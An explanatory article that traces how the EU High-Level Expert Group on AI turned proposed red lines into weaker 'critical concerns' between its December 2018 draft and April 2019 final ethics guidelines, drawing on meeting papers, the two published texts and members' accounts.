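# How red lines disappear from expert AI ethics guidelines during drafting

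## What a red line is and how an expert group writes guidelines

AI ethics guidelines set out how organisations ought to build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and usually have no legal force. Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups had written more than 80 by September 2019, according to *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Molavi Vasse'i, 2019). Public bodies often ask a committee of outside experts to write them. Some of these committees have discussed red lines, which are uses of AI that should never happen, and have then published a text in which the prohibitions are weaker or missing. The best-documented case is the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which had 52 members and worked from 2018 to 2020. In its published texts, uses that members had first discussed as red lines appear under the heading "critical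 concerns".

### One practice, four wordings

A red line is a use of AI, or an outcome, that a document rules out whatever the benefits. Campaigners still use the term in much this sense. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments launched at the United Nations in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". *Drawing the Line* (2026), by Global Partners Digital, asks for "clear prohibitions" on systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights.

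Much of what fills ethics guidelines resembles a prohibition without being one. Take citizen scoring, in which a public authority rates people's general conduct or character. Here are four invented sentences about it:

1. A principle: "Public authorities should respect the freedom and autonomy of citizens when they use AI."
2. A risk to be managed: "Citizen scoring can endanger autonomy, so authorities should assess and reduce its effects."
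3. A conditional permission: "Authorities may score citizens if they publish the method and let people opt out."
4. A red line: "Public authorities must not score citizens."

If an authority wants a scoring scheme, the principle only requires it to argue that the scheme respects autonomy. If scoring is treated as a risk to be managed, the authority writes an assessment and proceeds. Under the conditional permission, it has to provide a web page and an opt-out form, but can then point to explicit approval, so in one respect this wording protects citizens less than the bare principle does. Only the red line requires the authority to drop the scheme.

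A red line can still have a narrow scope. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) translates a passage of the EU's AI Act into formal logic. The passage prohibits AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only where the score leads to at least one of two listed results. Such limits define which practice a ban covers. A condition such as consent is different because the operator can meet it and continue the same practice.

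A red line can prohibit a use of AI or a behaviour of the system itself. A September 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, illustrates the difference with surveillance. A ban on the use means that nobody may deploy a system to watch public spaces, even if the system could do it, while a ban on the behaviour means that developers must build the system so that it will not do it, even on instruction. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that regulators can test a capability before release but can enforce a ban on a use only after misconduct or harm. Expert groups in 2018 and 2019 were mostly arguing about uses, which could not be tested in advance, so much depended on the wording.

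### From mandate to adopted text

The European Commission runs hundreds of expert groups under common rules. Its *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016* (2016) defines them as "consultative bodies" that supply advice and expertise. A group begins with a mandate, in which the Commission must set out the tasks as precisely as possible and name the type of advice it wants. Before drafting began, the AI HLEG's mandate had already specified two documents: ethics guidelines for people who build and deploy AI, and policy recommendations for EU institutions and member states.

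Officials normally choose members from applicants to a public call, which stays open for at least four weeks. They aim "as far as possible" for a balance of expertise, geography and interests. Some members serve in a personal capacity. They declare their interests beforehand and must act independently and in the public interest. Others represent an interest shared by several stakeholders, or an organisation such as a company, a trade union or a university. Public authorities can also be members.

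Fifty people cannot draft a document together, so they divide the work. Under the standard terms in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Decision of 30.5.2016* (2016), the Commission may set up sub-groups to examine specific questions and report back. Members may also have to act as rapporteurs, who each take charge of one topic, prepare material on it and bring it to the full group. Commission staff provide the secretariat, which writes the minutes under the chair's responsibility. The AI HLEG had a working group for each of its two documents. Two of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the machine-learning expert Urs Bergmann, had the job of defining the red lines.

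Smuha (2019), who coordinated the AI HLEG at the Commission, gives the timeline of the group's drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members first met in June 2018 and published a draft on 18 December. More than 500 contributors commented during a six-week public consultation. Representatives of the member states gave their views in January, the group revised the text over the following weeks, and the final version appeared on 8 April 2019. A prohibition could have changed at any of these points, but the public saw only the December draft and the final version.

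The AI HLEG adopted its guidelines by consensus, meaning without a vote and with no member maintaining an objection. The Commission's template makes consensus the default but lets a group fall back on a majority vote, in which case members on the losing side may attach their reasons. Any AI HLEG member could also decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. However, the first page of the guidelines carries a notice that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them, so a signature is evidence that a member accepted the document as a whole but rather poor evidence that they agreed with any one sentence.

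### Why the result binds nobody

Guidelines of this kind are soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and codes that set expectations but carry no legal penalty. An advisory group cannot make binding law. In the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the European Commission proposes legislation and the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, while a consultative body can only advise. The Commission has told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it remains "fully independent" in assessing what experts submit. Even a formal policy statement welcoming a group's report needs the agreement of all the commissioners.

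A red line in expert guidelines is a statement that something ought to be off limits. A company that crosses it may be breaking an existing law, but ignoring the guidelines is not itself illegal. Critics can quote a red line and legislators can copy it, but a softened version is less useful to both.

### How a prohibition weakens between drafts

Softening is any change between drafts that turns a prohibition into something weaker. It takes at least six forms, and a reader can check for each by comparing two versions of a text.

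| What happens to the prohibition | Test |
|---|---|
| It never enters a published draft | Does a working paper or early proposal contain a ban that no published draft contains? |
| Drafters rename it | Read only the headings: does the new one still mean "forbidden"? |
| Drafters move it somewhere less prominent | Would a reader who stops after the main requirements still come across it? |
| Drafters qualify it | Strike out the new "without consent" or "disproportionate": does the sentence now rule out more? |
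| Drafters reduce it to a footnote | Cover the notes: does the ban vanish? |
| Drafters leave it to the addressee's judgement | Who decides whether the use goes ahead: the drafters, or the organisation that wants it? |

Some of these forms are harder to spot than others. Finding a ban that was dropped before the first published draft requires working papers or someone who took part in the drafting. Qualification is easy to miss because the added words sound protective. A ban on scoring people "without consent" allows the scoring of anyone who has signed a form, and a ban on "disproportionate" scoring lets the authority decide for itself what is proportionate. The same document can also contain both stronger and weaker wording. In December 2018 the AI HLEG wrote that citizens should "never" be subject to systematic scoring by government, and a few pages later treated scoring as a danger "especially"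 when disproportionate or out of line with fundamental rights. The tests therefore need to cover the whole text, not only the section whose title suggests red lines.

Guidelines can be worded very sternly even when they leave the decision to the organisation they address. Smuha quotes the final guidelines, under which the use of a system "should not proceed in that form" where "no ethically acceptable trade-offs can be identified". This is a prohibition, but it names no practice, and the organisation that wants the system is also the one that looks for the trade-off.

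### Ethics washing

Critics of weakened guidelines often accuse their sponsors of ethics washing, which means using ethical debate or guidelines to delay, avoid or replace binding rules. Wagner made an early version of this charge in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), arguing that governments "unable or unwilling" to regulate were turning to ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option. Wagner's main example was the Commission's plan to base its AI guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, and Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for its implementation. Rewriting the rights as ethical advice turns them into "potential fundamental rights" that nobody can enforce in court.

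Metzinger gave a sharper definition in March 2019, while still a member of the AI HLEG. In slides on the European Parliament's website, he defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates "in order to" delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policy making or regulation. Wagner mostly describes an effect, which an observer can look for in what governments and companies do next. Metzinger's definition requires a purpose, which is much harder to establish. On either definition, deleting a red line is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethics washing. Guidelines full of strict prohibitions would still be ethics washing if a government used them to put off a law.

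Wagner also offered six minimum criteria for telling serious ethical frameworks from thin ones: early and regular involvement of outsiders, independent oversight, openness about why decisions were taken, a stable and justified list of standards, no substitution of ethics for rights, and a clear account of how the commitments relate to existing law. A group that drops a ban and publishes its reasons does better on openness than one that drops it silently, even if the two final texts are identical. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) uses "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake of dismissing ethical argument altogether because companies have abused the word "ethics".

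### Should guidelines contain red lines at all?

The argument for red lines is that they rule out a practice without weighing it against competing values. Guidelines built only from principles leave someone to do that weighing. Molavi Vasse'i argued that where power is unequal, the better-represented interest wins such conflicts, usually at the expense of citizens. The digital-rights organisation Access Now criticised the AI HLEG's reliance on ethics on related grounds, warning that people can dismiss the breach of an ethical principle as "collateral damage", whereas human rights must be respected in all circumstances.

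Drafters can still have respectable reasons for dropping a red line. The most practical is vagueness, though that is more often a reason to redraft a prohibition than to delete it. The OECD-hosted post, which favours red lines, concedes that a ban works only if its drafters can mark what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, and then shrink the grey area between the two. A ban on "power-seeking" by AI systems, for example, leaves it unclear whether a persuasive answer counts. Citizen scoring is also hard to define, since schools and driver licensing already score people, as the AI HLEG noted in its draft. The Global Call does not endorse any specific red lines and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

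Uncertainty about the facts is a stronger reason to leave out some red lines than others. The AI HLEG's members argued about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can, until the last hour of their last meeting, and many doubted that it belonged in the document. A group might understandably decline to prohibit something when its members disagree about whether it is possible. That reasoning doesn't apply to scoring or face recognition, which were in use at the time.

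Legitimate exceptions are harder to handle. The AI HLEG noted in its draft that identifying people automatically can help to detect fraud or terrorist financing, and even that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage in an armed conflict. Drafters can write a few exceptions into the scope of a ban. But members who think the benefits could justify the practice in general do not believe in the red line, and rewording it will not resolve that disagreement.

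The remaining objection concerns the mandate. Smuha replied to critics that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, so complaints to the group about their nature were "misplaced" or "wrongly addressed". A stronger version of this objection is that bans belong to legislators, who answer to voters. Metzinger comes close to agreeing in his slides, where he calls for binding, enforceable rules that have the legitimacy of a full democratic process. But a group asked to write a non-binding text can still write "never" in it, as the draft's sentence on government scoring shows.

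### What a changed text cannot show

Any of these reasons, or pressure from an interested party, might explain a given deletion, and the two drafts would look the same either way. Legal editing can produce similar changes. After commenters complained that the AI HLEG had blurred ethics and law, the group set up a small legal task force to go through the document.

Accounts of the AI HLEG differ on how its members divided. Molavi Vasse'i, relying on a newspaper article by Metzinger, wrote that industry members pushed to have the term "red line" erased. Smuha wrote that members' opinions on the most controversial points often did not divide by stakeholder group. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Smuha's examples are artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence, neither of which is a prohibited use. Each account also has a limitation, since Molavi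 Vasse'i relied on a disappointed participant and Smuha coordinated the group.

Drafts can establish what changed in a set of guidelines and roughly when, but official records alone do not show who wanted the change or whether they had the means to get it. The European Ombudsman had pressed for enough transparency that the public could know "whose viewpoints influenced the Commission". The Commission replied that expert work is collective, very often ends in consensus, and needs "closed discussions", although a group may choose to deliberate in public if the department agrees. Finding out who was behind a change therefore requires members' testimony, membership lists and lobbying records, as well as comparisons with other bodies that faced the same choice with different members.

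## Comparing the drafts of the EU guidelines, 2018 to 2019

The AI HLEG originally planned to include red lines in its ethics guidelines. Ten weeks after presenting that plan, the group published a draft that did not use the term. Its meeting papers, a report of a leaked draft and the two published texts document most of the change, but there is a gap in the weeks when the heading disappeared.

### From "Red Lines" to "Critical concerns"

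The High-Level Expert Group on AI met in Helsinki on 8 and 9 October 2018. Its slides for the meeting, *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), divide the guidelines into four parts: core values, implementation, a checklist based on use cases, and red lines. The rapporteurs for red lines are "Thomas & Urs" (Metzinger and Bergmann). In a diagram of the whole project, red lines have their own box, separate from the values and the checklist, so the planners did not yet treat them as a subtopic.

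Rapporteurs had to send in their sections by 21 October, and a master version would then circulate for comments. Members would fill the gaps by 16 November, finish by 3 December, and agree on a draft for public consultation at a meeting on 13 and 14 December. Rapporteurs also had to keep the latest version of every document on CircaBC, the Commission's file-sharing platform. Someone with those files could probably date each change to within a few days, which is not possible with the published drafts.

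The subgroup was still called "Red Lines" in November. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) sets aside three hours for "Red Lines (Thomas & Urs)" at a meeting in Brussels on 8 November. According to the slides for the same day, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the organisers wanted every member to join the core writing teams of two subgroups. The group's two documents had twelve subgroups between them, so if all 52 members had done this and spread out evenly, each subgroup would have had about nine writers. Most members would therefore not have helped write the red lines, although they could follow the work and comment. The timetable probably limited participation further, because at both meetings the red lines subgroup met at the same time as the subgroup on regulation, and members interested in both had to choose.

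Before the group published anything, a draft leaked. The law firm Freshfields, which had taken part in some of the group's workshops, wrote in a blog post that the draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", with a non-exhaustive list of applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". Freshfields quotes only those words and does not reproduce the list, so the post does not show how the drafters had worded each item. It does show that the red lines had reached a draft and were more than the name of a subgroup. The prohibition covers only EU territory, so on a literal reading a European company could still have built such a system for use elsewhere. Within the EU, the quoted phrase contains no exception for consent, proportionality or a legitimate purpose.

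The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its first official draft, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), on 18 December. Three of the four parts planned in October became chapters, in their original order. The fourth became a section of a little over two pages at the end of Chapter I, headed "Critical concerns raised by AI". It covers identification without consent, AI systems that pass for human, citizen scoring, lethal autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, Metzinger later listed the first four of these subjects as the rapporteurs' proposed red lines. The group kept these subjects in the draft but withdrew the judgement that they should not happen.

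Members wrote in the draft that the section had "sparked lively discussions" and that they had not agreed on how far the listed areas "raise concerns". They had yet to settle how worrying the practices were, a more basic question than whether to ban them. They made a similar admission about the long-term concerns, which they called "highly controversial", and asked the public for comments on both.

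None of the five items forbids the practice it describes. The closest is a line in the introduction that calls for "due care" over "what should not be done with AI" without specifying what that is. The draft's only flat prohibition on any of the five practices is the "never" sentence on government scoring, which appears four pages earlier in a list of fundamental rights. The October plan had assigned core values and red lines to different rapporteurs. Whoever toned down the red lines may have overlooked a sentence that another subgroup had written, or members may have accepted "never" in a passage about rights but not in a list of uses.

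### What the dates rule out

The heading most probably changed between 8 November, when the subgroup met under its old name, and 18 December. It may well have changed at the meeting of 13 and 14 December, where members were due to approve the draft. But Freshfields does not date the leaked draft, and the change could equally have happened during editing before or after that meeting.

The public consultation came too late to explain the removal of the red lines. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) records that the consultation began after the group presented the draft on 18 December and ended on 1 February 2019, two weeks later than the deadline Freshfields had reported. Respondents saw a draft that already used the heading "critical concerns", so any company or government that objected to red lines was objecting to something the group had already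 dropped.

People outside the group may still have had some influence. In October the organisers encouraged rapporteurs to put questions to the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to interested parties, and in November they told every subgroup to post some within a week. Officials from the member states joined the group for dinner in Helsinki, and Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner responsible for the digital economy, came to lunch the next day. These contacts were on the official programme, and the meeting papers do not record anyone using them to argue against red lines. But because of them, the dates rule out only the formal consultation as a cause, not pressure through other channels or a simple failure of the members to agree.

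A search for the words themselves gives the same date. Klöver and Fanta correctly reported that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines, but neither appears in the December draft either. A reader of their article could easily think the terms were removed in the last round of editing, in the spring, when they had already been missing for almost four months. The closest either text comes to the idea is in the advice to engineers. In December the group suggested building systems with "behaviour boundaries that must not be trespassed", and by April it was recommending a "black list" of things a system should never do. The group accepted absolute limits as a design technique, but did not specify the limits in these passages.

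### The December and April texts side by side

The European Commission published the final guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019. They keep all five concerns but revise each one, not all in the same direction.

| Concern | Draft of 18 December 2018 | Final text of 8 April 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | If neither existing law nor core values clearly justify it, the default assumption is that the person has not consented | Existing law must clearly justify it. If the legal basis is consent, the consent must be meaningful and verified. No default assumption | Mixed: a firmer legal test, but a weaker position for the individual |
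| Covert AI | People always have to know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Warns of manipulation on an unprecedented scale | People should always know when they interact directly with a machine. No warning about manipulation | Slightly weaker here, but stricter in another chapter |
| Citizen scoring | Government must never score citizens systematically (Chapter I). The concern itself covers public authorities and scoring "without consent" | No "never". Covers private actors too. Any scoring needs a clear justification and has to be proportionate and fair | Wider coverage, but no outright ban |
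| Lethal autonomous weapons | Humans must remain responsible for all casualties. The weapons can reduce collateral damage | Neither statement | Mixed |
| Long-term risks | Names artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI in the main text | Names such examples only in a footnote, which adds that many people find them unrealistic | Weaker |

The April 2019 version also omits the two admissions that members disagreed. Readers of the December 2018 draft could see that the list was contested and that the group wanted help with it. The April version presents the same subjects as examples of critical concerns, and only the footnote on long-term risks shows any sign of disagreement. The general disclaimer on the first page does not indicate that this section was harder to write than the others.

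### Identification and covert AI

The heading changed from "Identification without Consent" in December, which says what is wrong, to one in April that describes only an activity, identifying and tracking individuals with AI. The text under the heading changed correspondingly.

Under the December wording, a company that wanted to recognise faces in a shopping centre, without clear support in law or in the protection of core values, would have had to assume that shoppers had not consented unless it could show otherwise. Members had little faith in the consent people usually give online. They wrote that consumers consent "without consideration", and therefore described an ethical obligation to develop "entirely new and practical means" of verifying consent. The default assumption did not amount to a prohibition, because a company could still obtain real consent. But a company whose business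 model depends on scanning everyone who walks past would have struggled to do so.

In April the group replaced the default with a requirement that existing law clearly warrant automatic identification. This wording is stricter than December's, which let a company justify identification by "the protection of core values" instead. It is less clear how much the change adds, because EU data protection law already required a legal basis for processing personal data, as members had noted in December. A company that followed the April sentence would mostly be doing what it already had to do. The obligation to find better ways of obtaining consent also became narrower, applying only where consent is the legal basis.

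Lawyers seem to have made this change, possibly those on the group's legal task force. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, found that the final version went further into how the guidelines interact with existing legislation. The December draft defined trustworthy AI by two components, ethical purpose and technical robustness. The April version had three, with "lawful" first. A lawyer could reasonably have objected to an ethical presumption about consent that differed from the statutory rules.

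The list's entry on covert AI changed little. "Has to know" became "should know", and the group limited the rule to direct interactions. It also deleted the draft's main reason for the rule, a warning that people who control AI could otherwise manipulate others on an unprecedented scale. In both versions, developers can comply by letting people ask whether they are talking to a machine, and need not tell them first.

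The rule became stricter elsewhere in the April text, outside the list. Under transparency, one of the seven requirements, the group wrote that AI systems should not represent themselves as humans to users. This prohibits a behaviour, with no exception for consent, and the December draft's section on transparency had no equivalent. The assessment list at the end of the guidelines, a set of questions for organisations, also includes a question about whether users have been told that they are dealing with an AI system. Of the five subjects, this is the only one on which the group added something close to a red line between December and April. It was also probably the easiest for companies to accept, because a chatbot that discloses what it is can still do nearly everything it did before.

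### Citizen scoring

Scoring is the clearest example of softening between the two published texts, and it is also where the group made the most improvements.

The most important loss is the sentence with "never". A neighbouring sentence, also removed from the list of rights, would have entitled citizens to know about any automated treatment of their data by government bodies and to be systematically offered the chance to opt out. The April passage on citizens' rights contains only a general statement that AI could negatively affect those rights and that they need safeguarding.

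The right used the word "never" while the list of concerns used milder wording, a clash that a careful editor would have had to resolve. The group could have written "never" in both places, but it deleted the right instead. Consistency alone gave no particular reason to prefer the weaker sentence, so the choice suggests that members were not willing to defend the stronger one. The deletion does not show which members were unwilling, or why.

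The April text does, however, improve on the December draft. The December draft expressed concern about large-scale moral scoring by public authorities. The April text adds private actors, so it also covers a company that rates people's general character and sells the result. Its heading drops the qualification "without consent". The group stated that any form of citizen scoring can reduce people's autonomy and threaten non-discrimination. It added that transparency does not solve the problem, whereas in December a transparent procedure had been the main safeguard for narrower kinds of scoring, such as those in schools.

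The April version strengthened the rules on opting out of scoring systems in some ways but weakened them in another. In December, the group asked developers to build an opt-out into the technology wherever a scoring system was used in a limited domain, although it said only that an opt-out should "ideally" be provided. In April, it wrote that people should ideally be able to opt out without suffering for it, and that where this is impossible, they must have a way to challenge and correct their scores. But it now required developers to build in the opt-out only where fundamental rights made it necessary.

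Under the December sentence on rights, a city could not score every resident for good citizenship and use the scores to allocate parking permits. Under the April text, it could do so if it gave a clear justification, showed that the scheme was proportionate and fair, published its method, and let residents contest their scores. Many schemes should fail these conditions, but the city itself judges whether it has met them, and a city that wants the scheme badly enough will find a justification that it considers clear. The April conditions also apply to a private landlords' association that wants to score tenants, which the December prohibition did not cover. The revision protects more people in this respect, but it no longer protects anyone with an unconditional rule.

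### Weapons and long-term risks

The group cut two sentences from the passage on lethal autonomous weapons, one that restricted them and one that favoured them. In December the group had written that human beings "must remain, responsible and accountable for all casualties". The final text still requires accountability for AI systems in general, but no longer specifies who is accountable for deaths. The group also deleted its claim that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, for example by selectively saving children. That claim was a humanitarian argument for the weapons in a list of concerns, so removing it makes the passage more consistently critical.

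In both versions, the group supports a European Parliament resolution of 12 September 2018 that called for international negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The guidelines therefore endorse a ban in a sense, but neither version states one in its own words. The group's summary of the resolution mentions only a "common legally binding position" on questions such as human control and accountability, so a reader would have to look up the resolution to learn about the prohibition.

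The visibility of the long-term concerns changed more than their substance. The December draft named three developments in its main text and explained each in a footnote. Artificial consciousness might create large amounts of suffering in machines. Artificial moral agents, which would form and act on their own moral judgements, might undermine human responsibility. A general AI that improved itself without supervision might stop sharing human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. Members wrote that the probability of such scenarios might be "very low" and the potential harm "very high", and they recommended spending money on reducing the uncertainty.

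In April the main text has only a short paragraph, which recommends regularly assessing critical long-term concerns but doesn't name them. One footnote lists the examples, with the statement that many people consider them unrealistic. The explanations are gone. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", which overstates the change, though they also mentioned the footnote.

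The December draft called only for attention and research, and did not say that anyone should refrain from building conscious or self-improving machines. The change between the two published texts therefore did not soften a red line. Freshfields does not mention a prohibition on such work. If the leaked draft contained one, it had been removed by 18 December, along with the others.

### A new place in the document

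In the December 2018 draft, the critical concerns appeared in the chapter on "ethical purpose", which set out the values and principles that everyone dealing with AI "should comply with". They came directly after the principles, and the group introduced them as uses that "run counter" to those principles. Because of this order, readers learned what ethical AI required and then saw what it excluded.

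The April guidelines moved the concerns to a closing section of examples, after the three chapters covering the principles, the seven requirements and the assessment list. Within that section, they come second, after opportunities such as climate action, health care and education. An organisation that only wants to know what it has to do could reasonably stop before reaching them. The new arrangement is defensible, because examples often belong at the end and a chapter of general principles is easier to follow without a debate about weapons in the middle. But the move also changed the list from part of the account of what counts as ethical AI into an illustration of it.

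The summaries became vaguer too. The key guidance in the December draft was to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern". In April, this became advice to adopt adequate measures against risks when appropriate and in proportion to their size. Neither summary mentions scoring, face recognition or weapons. The European Commission page that presents the final guidelines lists the three components of trustworthy AI and all seven requirements, but does not mention the critical concerns.

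The concerns were also separate from the part of the guidelines that organisations were supposed to use. The December 2018 assessment list has dozens of questions, on topics from data quality to stop buttons, but none about whether a system scores citizens or selects human targets. From June to December 2019, the Commission had organisations test the April version of the list and suggest improvements, and the group published a revised version in July 2020. The critical concerns were not tested in this way, and they contained little that organisations could have tested.

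Two other plans from December might have given the text more force. The group had promised a mechanism for organisations to formally endorse the guidelines. It had also promised to work through four use cases in detail, one of them on profiling and law enforcement, where several of the former red lines would have come up. The April text contains neither. Organisations could still choose to follow the guidelines, but they had no public commitment to sign, so outsiders had no list of signatories to hold to account.

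### Qualifications outside the list

Some of the changes that matter most for prohibited uses are in passages that were never called red lines. In December 2018, the group's explanation of individual freedom included a call for protection from "direct or indirect coercion, surveillance, deception or manipulation". In April 2019, the group instead called for the mitigation of *illegitimate* coercion, *unjustified* surveillance and *unfair* manipulation, leaving only deception unqualified.

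Each adjective is defensible on its own. Police surveillance with a warrant is sometimes justified, and a law that forces drivers to stop at red lights is legitimate coercion. A lawyer might well have said that no government could comply with the December sentence. But the adjectives leave open who decides what is unjustified or unfair, and because the guidelines are addressed to the organisations that build and use AI, those organisations decide first. Replacing "protection" with "mitigation" has a similar effect, because an organisation can mitigate surveillance and still carry it out.

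The principle of human autonomy shows the same pattern. The December version lists several rights for anyone who uses an AI system, including a right to opt out and a right of withdrawal. The April version replaces this list with a statement that AI systems should not "unjustifiably" subordinate, coerce, deceive or manipulate people. It improves on the draft by naming more wrongs, but "unjustifiably" qualifies all of them. The word even raises the possibility of justified deception, which the explanation of individual freedom did not.

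The April text also added protections. It calls for an assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights, before development starts, wherever the system could affect those rights negatively. It also states that certain rights are absolute and cannot be weighed against anything else, and gives human dignity as the example. Metzinger's complaint to Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer had any non-negotiable ethical principles is therefore not quite accurate, since it has at least one. But the document doesn't state that any particular use of AI violates dignity and is therefore out of the question, so an organisation can accept the principle and never find that it applies.

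### The trade-off clause

The most important new restriction in the April text concerns conflicts between ethical requirements. In December the group had written that there was "no set way" to deal with such conflicts, and had advised organisations to communicate and document the trade-offs. An organisation that followed this advice could record that its system invaded people's privacy in exchange for better security, and go ahead with it.

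The April guidelines set out a procedure for trade-offs under the heading of accountability. The organisation identifies the interests and values that its system affects. If they conflict, it acknowledges the trade-off openly and evaluates it by the risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. If it finds no ethically acceptable trade-off, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". Otherwise it records its reasons, and whoever made the decision remains accountable for it and has to keep reviewing it. Inside Privacy also listed the fuller treatment of competing ethical requirements among the main differences from the draft.

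The trade-off clause is in one respect broader than any list of red lines could be. It applies to the development and use of every AI system, including kinds nobody had thought of in 2019. A list of prohibited practices becomes outdated, and companies can design around its definitions. A conscientious organisation could use the clause to abandon a project that no list mentions.

The trade-off procedure in the final guidelines only works if the organisation is conscientious. Suppose a police force wants to scan faces at a railway station. It could follow every step by weighing public safety against privacy and freedom of movement, deciding that deleting the images after a day makes the trade-off acceptable, and writing this down before it switches on the cameras. Someone who disagreed could use the document to dispute the reasoning, which is more than the December draft would have offered,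 but the guidelines give them nobody to appeal to. If the force had instead found the trade-off unacceptable, the words "in that form" would have left it free to change the design and try again.

The assessment list supports this reading. Its questions cover how organisations decide on trade-offs and whether they documented the decision, but not whether they have ever stopped a project as a result.

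The April text elsewhere states that the overall benefits of AI systems should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. This is a higher bar than requiring benefits merely to exceed risks, and an organisation that followed it would have to drop some profitable projects. But it still requires weighing benefits against risks, so it is not a red line. The group took a similar approach to predictive policing, the use of AI to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, which was its own example of a conflict between principles. It observed that predictive policing might reduce crime while involving surveillance that restricts people's liberty. It presented this as a dilemma for reasoned, evidence-based reflection, whereas a list of red lines would have had to specify whether the police may use it.

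## What members of the EU group say happened

Comparing the drafts shows that the red lines disappeared in the last weeks of 2018, but only people who took part can say who asked for their removal. Metzinger, one of the two rapporteurs for red lines, blames industry members of the group. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, names one of them. Smuha, the group's coordinator, describes a process that no single interest could have controlled.

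### The task

Metzinger, who taught at the University of Mainz, represented the European University Association in the group. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, organised several workshops and drew up a list of things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. According to Klöver and Fanta, one item went further than anything the group later published, because it covered research on autonomous weapons as well as their use.

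This part of the account is well supported because it matches the group's own planning slides. A company employee was jointly responsible for the red lines, so it is harder to describe what followed as a fight between ethicists and companies.

### Persuasion or an ultimatum?

Metzinger has said since April 2019 that industry members got the red lines removed. His description of how they did it varies.

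In his March 2019 slides on the European Parliament's website, Metzinger wrote that there were no non-negotiable red lines "any more" and, separately, that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". He connected the two points in April in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that accused the Commission's group of ethical whitewashing. According to the summary in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), he wrote that industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" of AI had removed the red lines. He told Klöver and Fanta that many industry representatives had pushed to erase the term from the whole document. In May he spoke to *WIRED*, whose article is available as the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech companies shaping the rules governing AI*. The article alleges that allies of the technology industry "convinced the broader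 group" not to draw any red lines.

EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), published at least two years after the guidelines, gives a more dramatic account. Metzinger said that after several meetings the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI, and that industry representatives had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

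All of these versions could be true. A faction can convince a group by threatening to leave it, and Metzinger had good reason to be discreet in the spring of 2019, when he still had a year of work ahead of him under the same chair. The ultimatum is the more serious charge because the other members may have given way without changing their minds, whereas persuasion is more or less what the Commission had set the group up for, however disappointing the outcome. The evidence for the ultimatum is also weaker, because it comes from Metzinger alone, long after the event, and he does not name the people who delivered it.

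Metzinger may also have been remembering more than one kind of threat. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview in the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre, he recalled companies saying openly that they would leave Europe if anyone started to regulate them. That is a familiar argument against legislation, and quite different from threatening to resign from an expert group. Metzinger partly accepted it, calling it a good argument that high ethical standards could drive innovative research, along with investors and scientists, to countries with lower standards.

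None of his accounts dates the ultimatum. If it happened, it probably came before 18 December 2018, because the word was already missing from the draft published that day. The phrase "after several meetings" would fit that timing, since the full group had met four times by mid-November.

Ala-Pietilä, who chaired the group, may have sympathised with the companies because of his background. His CV on Cargotec's website, *Pekka Ala-Pietilä*, lists the presidency of Nokia until 2005 and a seat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP from 2002 to 2021, which covers the expert group's whole existence. But any chair who needed 52 people to accept one text would have been tempted to cut a word that some of them refused to accept. EUobserver prints no reply from Ala-Pietilä.

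### Why Metzinger still praised the guidelines

In the op-ed, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and "the best in the world on the subject". He said much the same to members of the European Parliament and to Klöver and Fanta. According to Times Higher Education, he told a conference of university leaders in Paris that the guidelines were the "best thing we have on the planet right now".

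This was mostly a comparison with the United States and China, which in his view had nothing similar, but he also praised particular parts of the document. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a blog post by the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who was not a member of the group, quotes some of these passages from the op-ed. In them, Metzinger described the document's basis in European fundamental values as excellent and its abstract principles as "at least acceptable". He objected to what the group had done, or failed to do, with those principles.

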